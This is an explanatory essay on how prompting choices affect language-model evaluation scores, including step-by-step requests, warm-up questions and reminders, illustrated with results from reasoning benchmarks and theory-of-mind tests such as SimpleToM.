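Pushkin and colleagues predict that stronger models will eventually do best without any step-by-step instruction, but their results do not show this yet. "Let's think step by step" improved all three models, by 2.3 points for the two that were better at maths and by 14.1 for Llama. The evidence against worked examples is stronger. *From Medprompt to o1*, an earlier study of medical questions, found that they lowered the performance of o1-preview, an early version of o1.

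More detailed instructions do not necessarily help newer models either. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) tested models on a simulated chemistry problem in which one of 20 possible mechanisms governs a reaction. To single out the true mechanism, the model chooses the starting concentrations for up to five experiments. After each experiment, software reports how well every mechanism fits the results so far.

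The standard prompt told the model, in general terms, to keep track of plausible mechanisms and choose informative experiments. A second prompt spelled out four steps:

1. Update the list of plausible mechanisms from the latest results.
2. Identify how the remaining mechanisms differ.
3. Design an experiment that would expose the difference.
4. Predict what each mechanism would produce in that experiment.

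Kuroki and colleagues compared the two prompts on nine models, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 grading the written reasoning. Under the four-step prompt, the average grade for predictions rose for all nine models, while grades for experimental design changed less, rising for some models and falling for others. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.5 percentage points to a gain of 4.5, and all nine 95% confidence intervals included zero. Kuroki and colleagues point out that the accuracy results do not establish either that the four-step prompt improves accuracy or that the two prompts are equally good.

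The models could reason under both prompts, so the experiment compared detailed instructions with general ones rather than written steps with no steps. It also shows why better-looking reasoning is poor evidence of a better result. A prompt that asks for predictions will usually get them, and the graders saw only the text, not how informative the proposed experiment turned out to be.

### When built-in reasoning is off

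Asking a model to reason step by step can still have a large effect on its score when its built-in reasoning is off. An evaluator may switch it off to save money or to measure what the model can do without it. Luo, Ren and colleagues (*Capable yet Parsimonious*, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. With built-in reasoning off, the model solved 39.4% of the problems, and this rose to 60.6% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in the visible response.

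These percentages match 13 and 20 correct answers out of 33, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but it is far larger than the gains Meincke and colleagues found for reasoning models. More insistent wording did not raise the score above 60.6%, but other settings raised it to as much as 93.9%. An evaluator who only asked for visible steps would therefore have badly underestimated what this model could do.

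Gong and colleagues also found gains on their belief stories. Asking for steps raised the score of Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning off, from 52.5% to 64.7%, and that of DeepSeek-V3, which has no built-in reasoning, from 66.5% to 72.3%. But in their main comparison, the same models scored 58.6% and 69.4% without being asked for steps. Measured from those baselines, the gains would be only about six and three points.

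How much a model gains from a request for steps seems to depend on its training. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LongBench Pro*, tested 46 models on 1,500 tasks involving long documents in English and Chinese. For models without built-in reasoning, they compared a prompt that asked for an immediate answer with one that asked for steps. For models with a switch, they kept the direct-answer prompt and turned reasoning on or off. A selection of their results shows how widely the effect varied:

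| Model | Source of the reasoning | Score without | Score with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 21.1 | 20.1 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Prompt | 40.1 | 40.7 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 46.7 | 49.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Prompt | 52.5 | 63.8 | +11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Built in | 56.1 | 69.9 | +13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Built in | 51.7 | 67.8 | +16.2 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that prompting is no substitute for training a model to reason. The Llama results fit this conclusion and show that size alone is not enough, since the 405B model gained almost nothing. The result for Qwen3-235B-Instruct fits less clearly. The model has no built-in reasoning mode, yet a prompt gave it most of the gain that Claude Sonnet 4 got from turning its reasoning mode on. It had evidently learned in training to make use of written steps.

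The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. Chen and colleagues allowed about 1,000 tokens for a response without reasoning and 8,000 to 32,000 for one with it. Some of their tasks require long lists, which may not always have fit within the lower limit.

Reasoning helped much less on the hardest tasks. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 15.4 points on the easy tasks but by only 4.1 on those labelled extreme. Part of this gap comes from how the tasks were labelled, because a task counted as extreme if at most one of five leading models could solve it, and Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the five.

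Small models that otherwise answer directly can score much higher on many kinds of task when prompted to write out their steps. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared direct and step-by-step prompts on 25 tasks. Average accuracy rose from 46% with direct answers to 69% with written steps for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

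They then kept the direct-answer prompt but altered the model's hidden state (the numbers it has computed internally) once, before it began to answer. With a separate alteration for each question, accuracy rose to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, using a tenth of the tokens. Evaluators could not use this method in an ordinary test, because they would need the correct answer to find the right alteration. But the result suggests that a model's scores can understate what it is able to compute, even when it has been tested with both prompts and scored low on direct answers and much higher step by step.

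The step-by-step instruction therefore still matters for models that would otherwise answer at once, on questions that require intermediate steps. These models include older and smaller ones, and newer ones run with reasoning off. On tasks that depend on perception or on patterns that are hard to describe, a direct-answer prompt may produce a higher score, so an evaluator looking for the best achievable score should try both.

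## What do warm-up questions give the model?

A request to work step by step leaves the model to decide what the steps should be. A warm-up question makes part of that decision, and how large a part depends on what the question supplies. It can give the model practice in the format, bring out relevant facts, divide the problem into sub-questions, or direct attention to something already in the prompt. For the train question, in which a train leaves at 14:50, takes 95 minutes and arrives after the café has shut at 16:20, the options look like this:

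| What the warm-up supplies | Example | What work remains for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Practice in the format | A solved question about a bus and a bakery | It has to identify the arrival time as the thing to find, calculate it and compare it with 16:20. |
| Relevant facts | "List some facts that matter for this question." | It has the same three jobs, unless one of the facts it lists is the arrival time. |
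| A sub-question | "When does the train arrive?" | It has to calculate the arrival time and compare it with 16:20. |
| Attention to part of the prompt | "When does the café shut?" | It has the same three jobs as in the first row, but with a hint that closing time matters. |

The categories overlap, since a sub-question also directs attention. Who writes the question makes a large difference, because a model that writes "When does the train arrive?" unprompted has noticed on its own what to ask.

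### Practice in the format

With practice examples, the evaluator writes both the warm-up questions and their answers, and the model still has to do everything the target question requires. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002 with no examples and with examples that gave answers but no working. On number questions about short non-football passages from the DROP test, the examples raised the score from 43.9% to 58.8%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the score rose only from 16.4% to 17.1%. The examples probably showed the model what sort of answer the test expected, which helps little if the model can't work out the answer without writing out the steps.

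The effect also varies between models. In *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4's score on high-school physics rose from 69.4% to 78.4% with a single practice example, while the score of Google's PaLM 2-L fell from 66.4% to 64.0%.

Another result looks like an effect of practice but has a different explanation. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts and answer one another's questions. The questions had no true answers, but the model writing each one had to mark one of four options as correct. The other models picked the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This rose to 86% when the question-writing model first wrote a paragraph about the concept, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph. When a model wrote five questions in a row, models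 picked the marked option slightly more often on the later questions.

The answering model received each question in a fresh conversation, so it had no practice. The earlier questions affected only the writer, whose inventions became more predictable to other models. The result therefore doesn't show that answering one question makes a model better at the next.

### Recall of relevant facts

A model may have learned a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites studies that found the correct answer in a model's internal state when its output was wrong. It also cites a 2026 study that found that frontier models are limited by recall rather than storage.

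Even the wording of a request can determine whether a model recalls a fact it has learned. In an experiment from *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), two models learned new facts from identical sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y." One had previously seen other capitals only in such sentences, while the other had also seen them in forms such as "Capital of A: B". Both could complete "The capital of X is" for nearly every new fact. When prompted with "Capital of X:", the model trained on varied forms answered correctly for 97.7% of the facts, while the other almost never did.

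*Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge* (Yu, An and Schubert, 2024) introduced PREP, a general method for drawing out facts from a model. The user shows a model the target question and asks it to list relevant facts without answering. The user then pastes the list into a new conversation and asks the target question. The researchers wrote a single request for facts to use with every question. The model has to decide which facts matter, recall them and use them.

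Three models answered 100 questions about materials. In one question, they had to say whether a golf ball or a clear vase is less likely to share a material with a pop-up mosquito net. The answer is the vase, because golf balls and mosquito nets both contain plastic. The models averaged 58.7% when asked directly, 65.3% with "Let's think step by step" and 67.7% with PREP. In another version of the request, the models were told specifically to list the parts of each object and their materials. This raised the average to 69.0%, only four more correct answers out of 300. The models needed little help choosing the facts, perhaps because the target question itself mentions materials.

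Where the facts appeared mattered more. When the models listed facts and then answered in the same conversation, they averaged 59.7%, just one point higher than when they were asked directly. Yu, An and Schubert think models make better use of information that seems to come from the user, because they were trained to follow the user's instructions. An evaluator who asks for facts and then asks the target question in the same conversation could miss most of the benefit.

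Another method, generated knowledge prompting, can use one model to recall the facts and another to answer. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 five examples of questions paired with helpful facts, and had it write up to 20 facts for each new question. Google's T5 model then answered the question once with each fact, and the software kept the answer T5 gave with the highest confidence. On QASC, a set of school science questions, this raised T5's score from 44.9% to 55.0%. For example, when asked for the main food of sponges, T5 changed its answer from "cartilage" to "krill and plankton" after it was given the sentence "Sponges eat bacteria and other tiny organisms".

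T5 only had to use the facts, so the 55.0% is a combined score for the two models. But GPT-3 also gained 9.0% from its own facts on a test of everyday numbers, such as how many wings a penguin has. It evidently contained information that it did not use when asked directly.

In step-back prompting, the model writes the warm-up question too. Zheng and colleagues first showed PaLM 2-L how to turn a specific question into a more general one. When asked which school Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954, the model first wrote a question about her whole education, answered it, and then looked for the right dates. The method raised the model's score on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, from 41.5% to 66.0%.

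For physics questions, the model recalled the relevant principle, such as the ideal gas law, before it answered. Its score rose from 66.4% to 73.2%. More than 90% of the remaining errors came after the recall step, mainly in the reasoning and the maths, so better recall could have added little more.

### Division into sub-questions

In least-to-most prompting, the model divides a problem into smaller questions and answers them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues tested this on SCAN, a set of commands that the model must translate into actions. For instance, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. The researchers gave code-davinci-002 eight examples of how to divide a command and 14 of how to translate one. The model then translated 99.7% of the test commands correctly, compared with 16.2% when it had only the 14 translation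 examples.

The model wrote the sub-questions itself, but it had seen examples of how to divide this type of problem. On GSM8K, where the problems are less uniform, the method raised the score only from 60.9% to 62.4%. The model could solve almost all the problems it had failed once a person wrote the sub-questions. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues found this unsurprising because anyone who can divide a problem into parts they can solve has essentially solved it. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who writes the sub-questions has essentially solved the problem for the model.

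Press and colleagues (2022) proposed a related method, self-ask, in which worked examples lead the model to write and answer follow-up questions before giving a final answer. They also defined the compositionality gap, which is how often a model gets a combined question wrong when it has answered both sub-questions correctly. If a model answers both sub-questions correctly in 80 cases, but the combined question in only 48 of them, the gap is 32 out of 80, or 40%.

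*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of three small models on 20 two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country in which *Hamlet* is set?" Each model knew at least 19 of the 20 facts needed for the first step (*Hamlet* is set in Denmark) and all 20 needed for the second (the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen), but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. A typical mistake was to stop after the first step and answer "Denmark".

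Larger models have the problem too. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on four tasks, including giving the birth year of a book's author and the Spanish word for the opposite of an English one. For Meta's Llama 3 models, the gap shrank from 72% with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion, but most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and there was none from 70 billion to 405 billion. The gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for its reasoning model o4-mini. It was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

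The reason may be that a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes research on models' internal states which found that a model often retrieves the linking fact, such as "Denmark", but does not use it in its later layers. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that larger models get better at the first retrieval but barely improve at the second. A warm-up question that gets the model to write "Denmark" helps in the same way as written steps do.

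Some apparent failures to combine facts may be due to unreliable knowledge, since a model can answer a sub-question correctly once and then get it wrong when the wording changes. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore required models to answer the sub-question correctly both in its original wording and in several others. This removed 15–44% of the cases that would have passed if one correct answer were enough.

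Three models knew dates almost equally well but still differed widely in how often they failed to put two events in order: one failed in none of 17 cases, another in three of 25 and a third in nine of 19. The samples are small, but the difference between none and nearly half is hard to attribute to chance. Letting the models write out their reasoning cut such failures to between a third and a fifth, so they could often combine the facts when they could work in writing.

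### Attention to a fact or a viewpoint

Sometimes the prompt contains everything the model needs, along with something that misleads it. Suppose a woman fills a customer's cup with whole milk, and a man swaps it for oat milk while she isn't looking. Which milk does the woman think the customer got? Models often answered such questions based on what had really happened. In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this with a method called SimToM (not to be confused with SimpleToM, a test described in the next section).

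SimToM first gives the model the story and asks which events the woman knows about. The researchers wrote this warm-up question, and software inserts the character's name. A second prompt contains only the events the model listed and the target question. The model then only has to answer that question from the shortened story, which omits the swap if the model filtered the events correctly.

The team tested GPT-3.5 on questions about false beliefs from BigToM, a set of stories with two possible answers to each question:

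| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Story and target question | 41.0% |
| The same, with a request to reason step by step | 56.3% |
| Request for reasoning, then the target question in a second prompt | 37.3% |
| SimToM's two steps in a single prompt | 50.8% |
| SimToM | 70.5% |
| SimToM with events selected by people | 96.0% |

Splitting the work over two prompts did not help by itself, as the third row shows. The gain came from asking about the character's viewpoint and then removing the rest of the story. This method may not suit other tests of viewpoint, such as the Director Task, in which one person follows instructions from another who can't see everything.

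Current models can also miss something important when nobody points it out. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts, for example, which children would come to harm if an agency did not step in. Some children in the agency's records did well because they received help. A program trained on all the records may rate such children as low-risk, although they most need help. One remedy is to train the program only on cases where the agency did not step in.

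Without a hint, the five newest models wrote code that dealt with this problem in 23% of responses about child welfare, 2% about healthcare and 78% about employment. When the prompt described the intervention and the purpose of the predictions, they dealt with it nearly every time. The description directs attention in the same way as a warm-up question. Most of the failures happened because the models didn't apply a remedy they already knew unless given a hint.

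### Noticing, computing and comparing

The train question makes it possible to put numbers on these effects. Suppose a model notices that the arrival time matters with probability 0.5, computes it correctly with probability 0.95, and compares it correctly with the closing time with probability 0.9. If the steps are independent and lucky guesses don't count, the chance of success is the product of the probabilities for the steps the model has to do itself:

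| Version | Calculation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 42.75% |
| After "When does the train arrive?" | 0.95 × 0.9 | 85.5% |
| With "16:25" supplied | 0.9 | 90% |

The warm-up question adds 42.75 points, which estimates how often the model fails only because it doesn't notice what to compute. Supplying the answer adds another 4.5 points, which estimates how often the model notices, with or without help, and would compare correctly but gets the sum wrong. The remaining 10 points are failures to compare.

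The model fails to notice half the time, but the first difference is less than 50 points because in some of those cases it would have made a later mistake anyway. Dividing the scores gives the probabilities. The chance of noticing is 42.75 / 85.5, or 0.5, and the chance of computing correctly is 85.5 / 90, or 0.95. An evaluator who saw only the 85.5% might think the model reliable at such questions, when it would fail more than half of them on its own.

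Wilf and colleagues' scores of 41.0%, 70.5% and 96.0% correspond to these three versions. Dividing each score by the next in the same way gives 0.58 for adopting the character's viewpoint unprompted and 0.73 for filtering the events correctly when asked. These figures are rough because SimToM also removes the misleading part of the story, and because the team tested the human-selected events on a smaller sample of questions.

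Guessing is one reason the calculation can go wrong. If the model guesses "yes" or "no" at random whenever a step fails, half of its failures become correct answers. The three scores then rise to 71.4%, 92.75% and 95%, and both differences shrink by half. Correcting for guessing is risky because failures aren't always random. GPT-3.5 scored 41.0% on BigToM, below the 50% that guessing would give, because the true state of affairs drew it towards the wrong answer.

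The calculation also assumes that comparing is equally hard in every version. The compositionality gap suggests that it is harder for a model that has to answer at once. Suppose the model compares correctly only 60% of the time when it hasn't written the arrival time down. Its unaided score is then 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.6, or 28.5%, and dividing by 85.5% gives one third. The evaluator would conclude that the model notices a third of the time, when it notices half the time. Allowing written steps in both versions reduces this error, because a model that notices the arrival time can then write it down.

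Across a whole test, the steps are rarely independent either. If the model compares well on the same questions where it notices what matters, the unaided score will be higher than the product of the averages. Suppose that on half the questions the model notices with probability 0.9 and always compares correctly, and that on the rest it notices with probability 0.1 and compares correctly with probability 0.8. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.9, but the unaided score is 46.55%, and the division gives 0.54 as the chance of noticing.

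Noticing that something matters may be a separate step from acting on it. In Zhang and Coston's test without a hint, 57% of the newest models' responses about child welfare mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes but came with code that did not deal with it. A model could also remark that the train's arrival time matters and then answer without working it out. A warm-up question makes the model produce the arrival time, so the gain in its score includes both cases where it would not have noticed that the time matters and cases where it would have noticed but not worked it out.

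## Does a higher score after a warm-up question measure the same ability?

A model may answer the train question correctly only after someone asks when the train arrives. It may already have had the ability but failed to show it on the plain question, for example because it had to answer at once. Or working out what to ask may be part of the ability, and the evaluator did that part for the model. Both explanations fit the same two scores, so a paired baseline can't distinguish them. Varying the content of the warm-up helps, but the evaluator also has to say what the test is supposed to measure.

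### The mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested theory of mind with 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one of them, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three separate questions about each story, with two options for each:

- **Knowledge:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? She isn't, because she can't see into a closed can.
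- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? She will pay.
- **Judgement:** Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? It was, since she had no way of knowing about the mould.

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer what Mary knows from ordinary facts about cans and shops. Other stories involve second-hand goods with hidden flaws, or cheating in an exam on another floor. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues discarded any in which at least one of three human checkers found a fault.

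| Model | Knowledge | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so a model that scores 10% or 15% is consistently answering as if Mary knew what the reader knows. People who answered the questions for a sample of 50 stories did about equally well on all three types of question.

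The judgement scores might also be low because models take "reasonable" to mean "wise, given all the facts", and buying mouldy crisps is not wise. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, including whether it was wrong of Mary to pay, and no score exceeded 30%. The word "reasonable" alone therefore doesn't explain the low scores, but a model that judges actions by their outcome would fail every version.

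The behaviour scores also varied by subject. In stories about healthcare products, models predicted behaviour almost as well as they answered the knowledge questions. Gu and colleagues suspect that safety training has made models more alert when health is involved. If so, the models can connect what people know with what they do, but only some subjects prompt the models to do so.

### Reminding the model of its own answer

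Gu and colleagues then used the knowledge question as a warm-up. After the story, the prompt contained the question about whether Mary was aware of the mould, the model's own answer, and finally the question about what she would do. The evaluator supplied no new facts about Mary. GPT-4o's score on behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%.

They also tried telling the model to think step by step. In a second version, they added that it should think carefully about what each person is or is not aware of.

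| Addition to the prompt | GPT-4o, behaviour | GPT-4o, judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 15.3% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| General request for steps | 62.8% | 39.2% | 77.2% | 39.4% |
| Reminder | 82.8% | 42.2% | 96.9% | 84.1% |
| Request for steps that mentions awareness | 87.4% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 77.8% |
| Reminder and request that mentions awareness | 93.5% | 94.7% | 96.9% | 96.5% |

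The general request for steps helped GPT-4o much less than the reminder did, so a lack of room to reason was evidently not its main problem. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox and a neighbour sees her carrying it. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It never considered that the neighbour couldn't know about the snake. When the instruction mentioned awareness, GPT-4o did consider this and predicted that the neighbour would offer to help.

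That instruction doesn't mention snakes or neighbours and would suit almost any story about people, but it still tells the model what kind of thing to look for. The reminder is more specific because it picks out one person and one fact.

On judgement, GPT-4o scored below chance with the reminder alone, and Llama 3.1 405B scored only 25.8%. These models had just read their own statement that Mary didn't know about the mould, but they still called her purchase unreasonable. Failing to notice that her knowledge mattered can't fully explain those answers. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54.6% to 27.2%.

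With both kinds of help, all three large models tested scored above 90% on both types of question. This could mean that the models had the ability but needed help to use it. Gu and colleagues interpret the result the opposite way, calling the help hand-holding and the need for it a sign of fragility.

### Was it the question or the answer?

The reminder adds a question, which suggests that Mary's knowledge matters, and an answer, which the model can use in its next step. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the two by giving 200 behaviour questions from SimpleToM, in four versions, to Jev, a model that writes no text and only chooses among the options it receives.

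| Addition to the prompt | Jev's score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.0% |
| The knowledge question, without an answer | 80.5% |
| The knowledge question and Jev's own answer | 88.5% |
| The knowledge question and the opposite answer | 75.5% |

About two thirds of the gain came from the question alone. Jev scored higher even with the opposite answer, which is usually false for these stories, than with no warm-up. The evaluator helped mainly by pointing Jev to the right topic, which supports the view that the warm-up did part of the task for Jev. The answer also mattered, since reversing it lowered the score by 13 points.

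Chung and colleagues tested four other models of the same type on the same 200 questions and 200 more from BigToM, the set of false-belief stories that Wilf and colleagues used. These models benefited much less from the unanswered question, which changed their scores by between −6.5 and +4 points. They may have been unable to act on its hint about what matters.

SimpleToM has a weakness that affects all these results. The main character is always unaware of the important fact, so the right answer to the knowledge question is always "no", and the right prediction is always what an uninformed person would do. When Chung and colleagues replaced Jev's answers with a fixed "No", Jev made exactly the same choices and again scored 88.5%. The last eight points of the gain are therefore not evidence that Jev's reading of each story helped.

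A model that tends to answer "no" would also score high on the knowledge questions, whatever it understood. Gu and colleagues used only uninformed characters because, if Mary knew about the mould, a model could predict from the facts alone that she would report it, without considering her mind. But a few stories in which she opens the can first would be a useful control. In those stories, a reminder that she knows about the mould should lead the model to predict that she reports it, while a habit of choosing the uninformed action would lower the model's score.

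### The follow-up of October 2026

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, stated the two explanations as hypotheses. Either a model lacks some of the reasoning needed to get from a person's knowledge to their behaviour, or it has what it needs and often fails to apply it. They repeated the reminder experiment on three models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters:

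| Model | Knowledge | Behaviour | Behaviour with reminder | Judgement | Judgement with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 28.9% | 63.2% | 26.2% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.4% | 50.7% | 62.0% | 74.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 100.0% | 69.6% | 74.8% | 3.1% | 17.6% |

GPT-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the newest of the three. It answered every knowledge question correctly and then judged almost every uninformed action unreasonable. However, Saxena and colleagues scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the two answers, so in the plain test GPT-oss could not do its usual reasoning before answering.

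The scoring method seems to affect results a great deal. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74.0% on judgement in the follow-up but 23.4% in the original study, where models had to write the letter of their answer. Llama 3.1 8B instead dropped from 54.6% in the original to 26.2% in the follow-up. Both differences are larger than the reminder's effect on judgement in the follow-up, so these scores are a poor guide to what small models understand about reasonable behaviour.

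Saxena and colleagues also replaced the reminder with a solved example of a behaviour question from the same type of scenario. This raised Llama's score on behaviour from 28.9% to 66.0% but lowered its score on judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught Llama to reason from what people know, its judgement score should have risen too. Llama may have learned to prefer the uninformed action, which is always the right answer to the behaviour question. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that even their experiments with examples from other scenarios don't isolate such effects.

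Another test, DynToM, uses stories with five scenes, and its harder questions ask how a character's beliefs or feelings change from scene to scene. Here the models got far more help, in the form of a table listing the characters' correct mental states in every scene. The table raised Qwen's overall score from 35.7% to 42.2%, Llama's from 19.7% to 22.0% and GPT-oss's from 13.0% to 14.5%. Guessing gives about 14%, because each question has seven or eight options. The models were given the relevant facts and mostly couldn't use them, at least with this form of prompt.

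The results support the idea that models have an unused ability to answer some questions about behaviour. The support is much weaker for questions about judgement or about beliefs that change over time. Saxena and colleagues are careful about both hypotheses, because a model that improves with help may have lacked something it needed beforehand, and a model that fails despite help may still have been able to succeed.

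Their experiments don't show whether the gap persists in the strongest models. GPT-5 still had a large gap in the original study. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored 49.7% on 891 SimpleToM questions in Chung and colleagues' main test. That figure combines the question types, but it suggests that newer models are unlikely to have overcome the problem when they answer without help.

### Obstacles that hide an ability

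Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for features of a test that make it harder but aren't part of what it is meant to measure. A child who understands what other people believe may still fail a test of that understanding because they misunderstand the question or forget a detail of the story. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

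The study tested four abilities, each in a more and a less demanding way. In the more demanding test of word prediction, the model had to answer a question about which word was most likely to come next in a text. The less demanding test had no question and simply measured the probability that the model gave to the right word. For puzzles with patterns of digits, the model had to write the missing digits in the more demanding test, but in the other it only had to give the correct option a higher probability than the other options.

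Models generally did better on the less demanding version, and the difference tended to be greater for smaller models. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four abilities. Hu and Frank also followed one model through its training, and its abilities showed earlier on the less demanding versions. A small model's failure on a demanding test is therefore particularly weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

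The reminder doesn't quite fit this pattern. GPT-3.5 gained less than five points on behaviour, but its own answers about knowledge were mostly wrong, so the reminder often misled it. The other seven models that Gu and colleagues tested this way gained between 21 and 38 points, and the weaker ones didn't clearly gain more. Hu and Frank's easier versions also changed only how the model had to respond, whereas the reminder indicates what to consider.

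Whether remembering to consider what a person knows counts as a task demand depends on what the test is meant to measure. In Hu and Frank's arithmetic example, larger numbers make the sums themselves harder, while word problems add a different kind of demand. If SimpleToM is meant to measure whether a model can get from "Mary doesn't know" to "Mary will pay", then remembering to ask what Mary knows is a separate demand, and the reminder makes the test a purer measure of that inference. If it is meant to measure how well a model understands people in everyday situations, asking that question is a large part of the ability.

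Practice raises a similar issue. Hu and Frank cite Lampinen (2023) as one attempt to make comparisons between humans and models fair. Giving models the same practice as the human participants would remove an obstacle that only the models faced. Practice doesn't normally show the model what matters in the target question, so a gain after practice is easier to credit to the model than a gain after a reminder. The evaluator still has to check that the practice examples don't reveal a pattern in the answers, as the example given to Llama may have done.

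### How many bonks are in a quoit?

An early dispute about GPT-3 shows how quickly a new prompt can overturn a claim that a model can't do something. In July 2020, Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* described a test that used OpenAI's suggested default prompt, which began with five ordinary questions and their answers. GPT-3 then answered many sensible questions well, but it also answered nonsense questions as if they were sensible. It answered that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit, and when asked whether it understood these questions, it replied that it did. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to object to nonsense questions.

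Nick Cammarata of OpenAI disagreed. In a reply quoted in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Cammarata argued that GPT-3 was only continuing the conversation as it expected the AI in it to do, rather than trying to be right. In Lacker's prompt, that AI had answered every question. Cammarata added an introduction saying that a brilliant AI answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then answered the question about bonks with "yo be real". Lacker's post also notes that GPT-3's behaviour can change drastically with the prompt, and links to Cammarata's version.

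*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* then tests the idea with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 correctly identified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. Some of its mistakes came from the examples. It first called "How does a computer hard drive work?" nonsense, apparently because both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions fixed the problem. It also labeled a sensible question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows as nonsense, because one nonsense example had mentioned rainbows and Hawaii.

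The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. To test this, Davis (2022) used a similar prompt that also allowed the answer "I don't know". GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, an odd but meaningful question. Davis judged that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample, but not reliably.

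Cammarata's prompt showed that GPT-3 could sometimes object to nonsense, but Davis's examples make clear that it did not show exactly what GPT-3 could recognise. The prompt also included a warning that some questions would be nonsense. Lacker was interested in a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person and gives no such warning, so for his purpose GPT-3's failure under the plain prompt was a real failure.

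### When nobody asks first

The same objection applies to SimpleToM. Gu and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that has read complaints about a growth hormone in a restaurant's burgers. Matt, a professional athlete, often eats there and doesn't know about the hormone. If the assistant assumes he has read the complaints too, it will expect him to refuse the burger and won't warn him, and he may then fail a drug test.

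If someone asked the assistant whether Matt knew about the hormone, it might well say no. But Matt can't ask, because he would have to know about the hormone to think of the question. In stories of this kind, the person who most needs the warm-up question can't ask it, even if they have plenty of time and write prompts well.

A related test, *BASIS* (2026), measures whether models take a user's beliefs into account when they propose solutions. In most of the combinations tested, explicitly considering the user's mental state improved the solutions more than general step-by-step prompting did. Information about the wrong mental state made the solutions worse. A good answer to a practical request thus depends partly on working out what the user believes, which users rarely state.

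*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models seem to take a character's viewpoint when they need to, without being asked. They also sometimes remark in their reasoning that a story is a classic false-belief test. Recognising the test would give a model a cue to consider beliefs, which it would not get in everyday situations.

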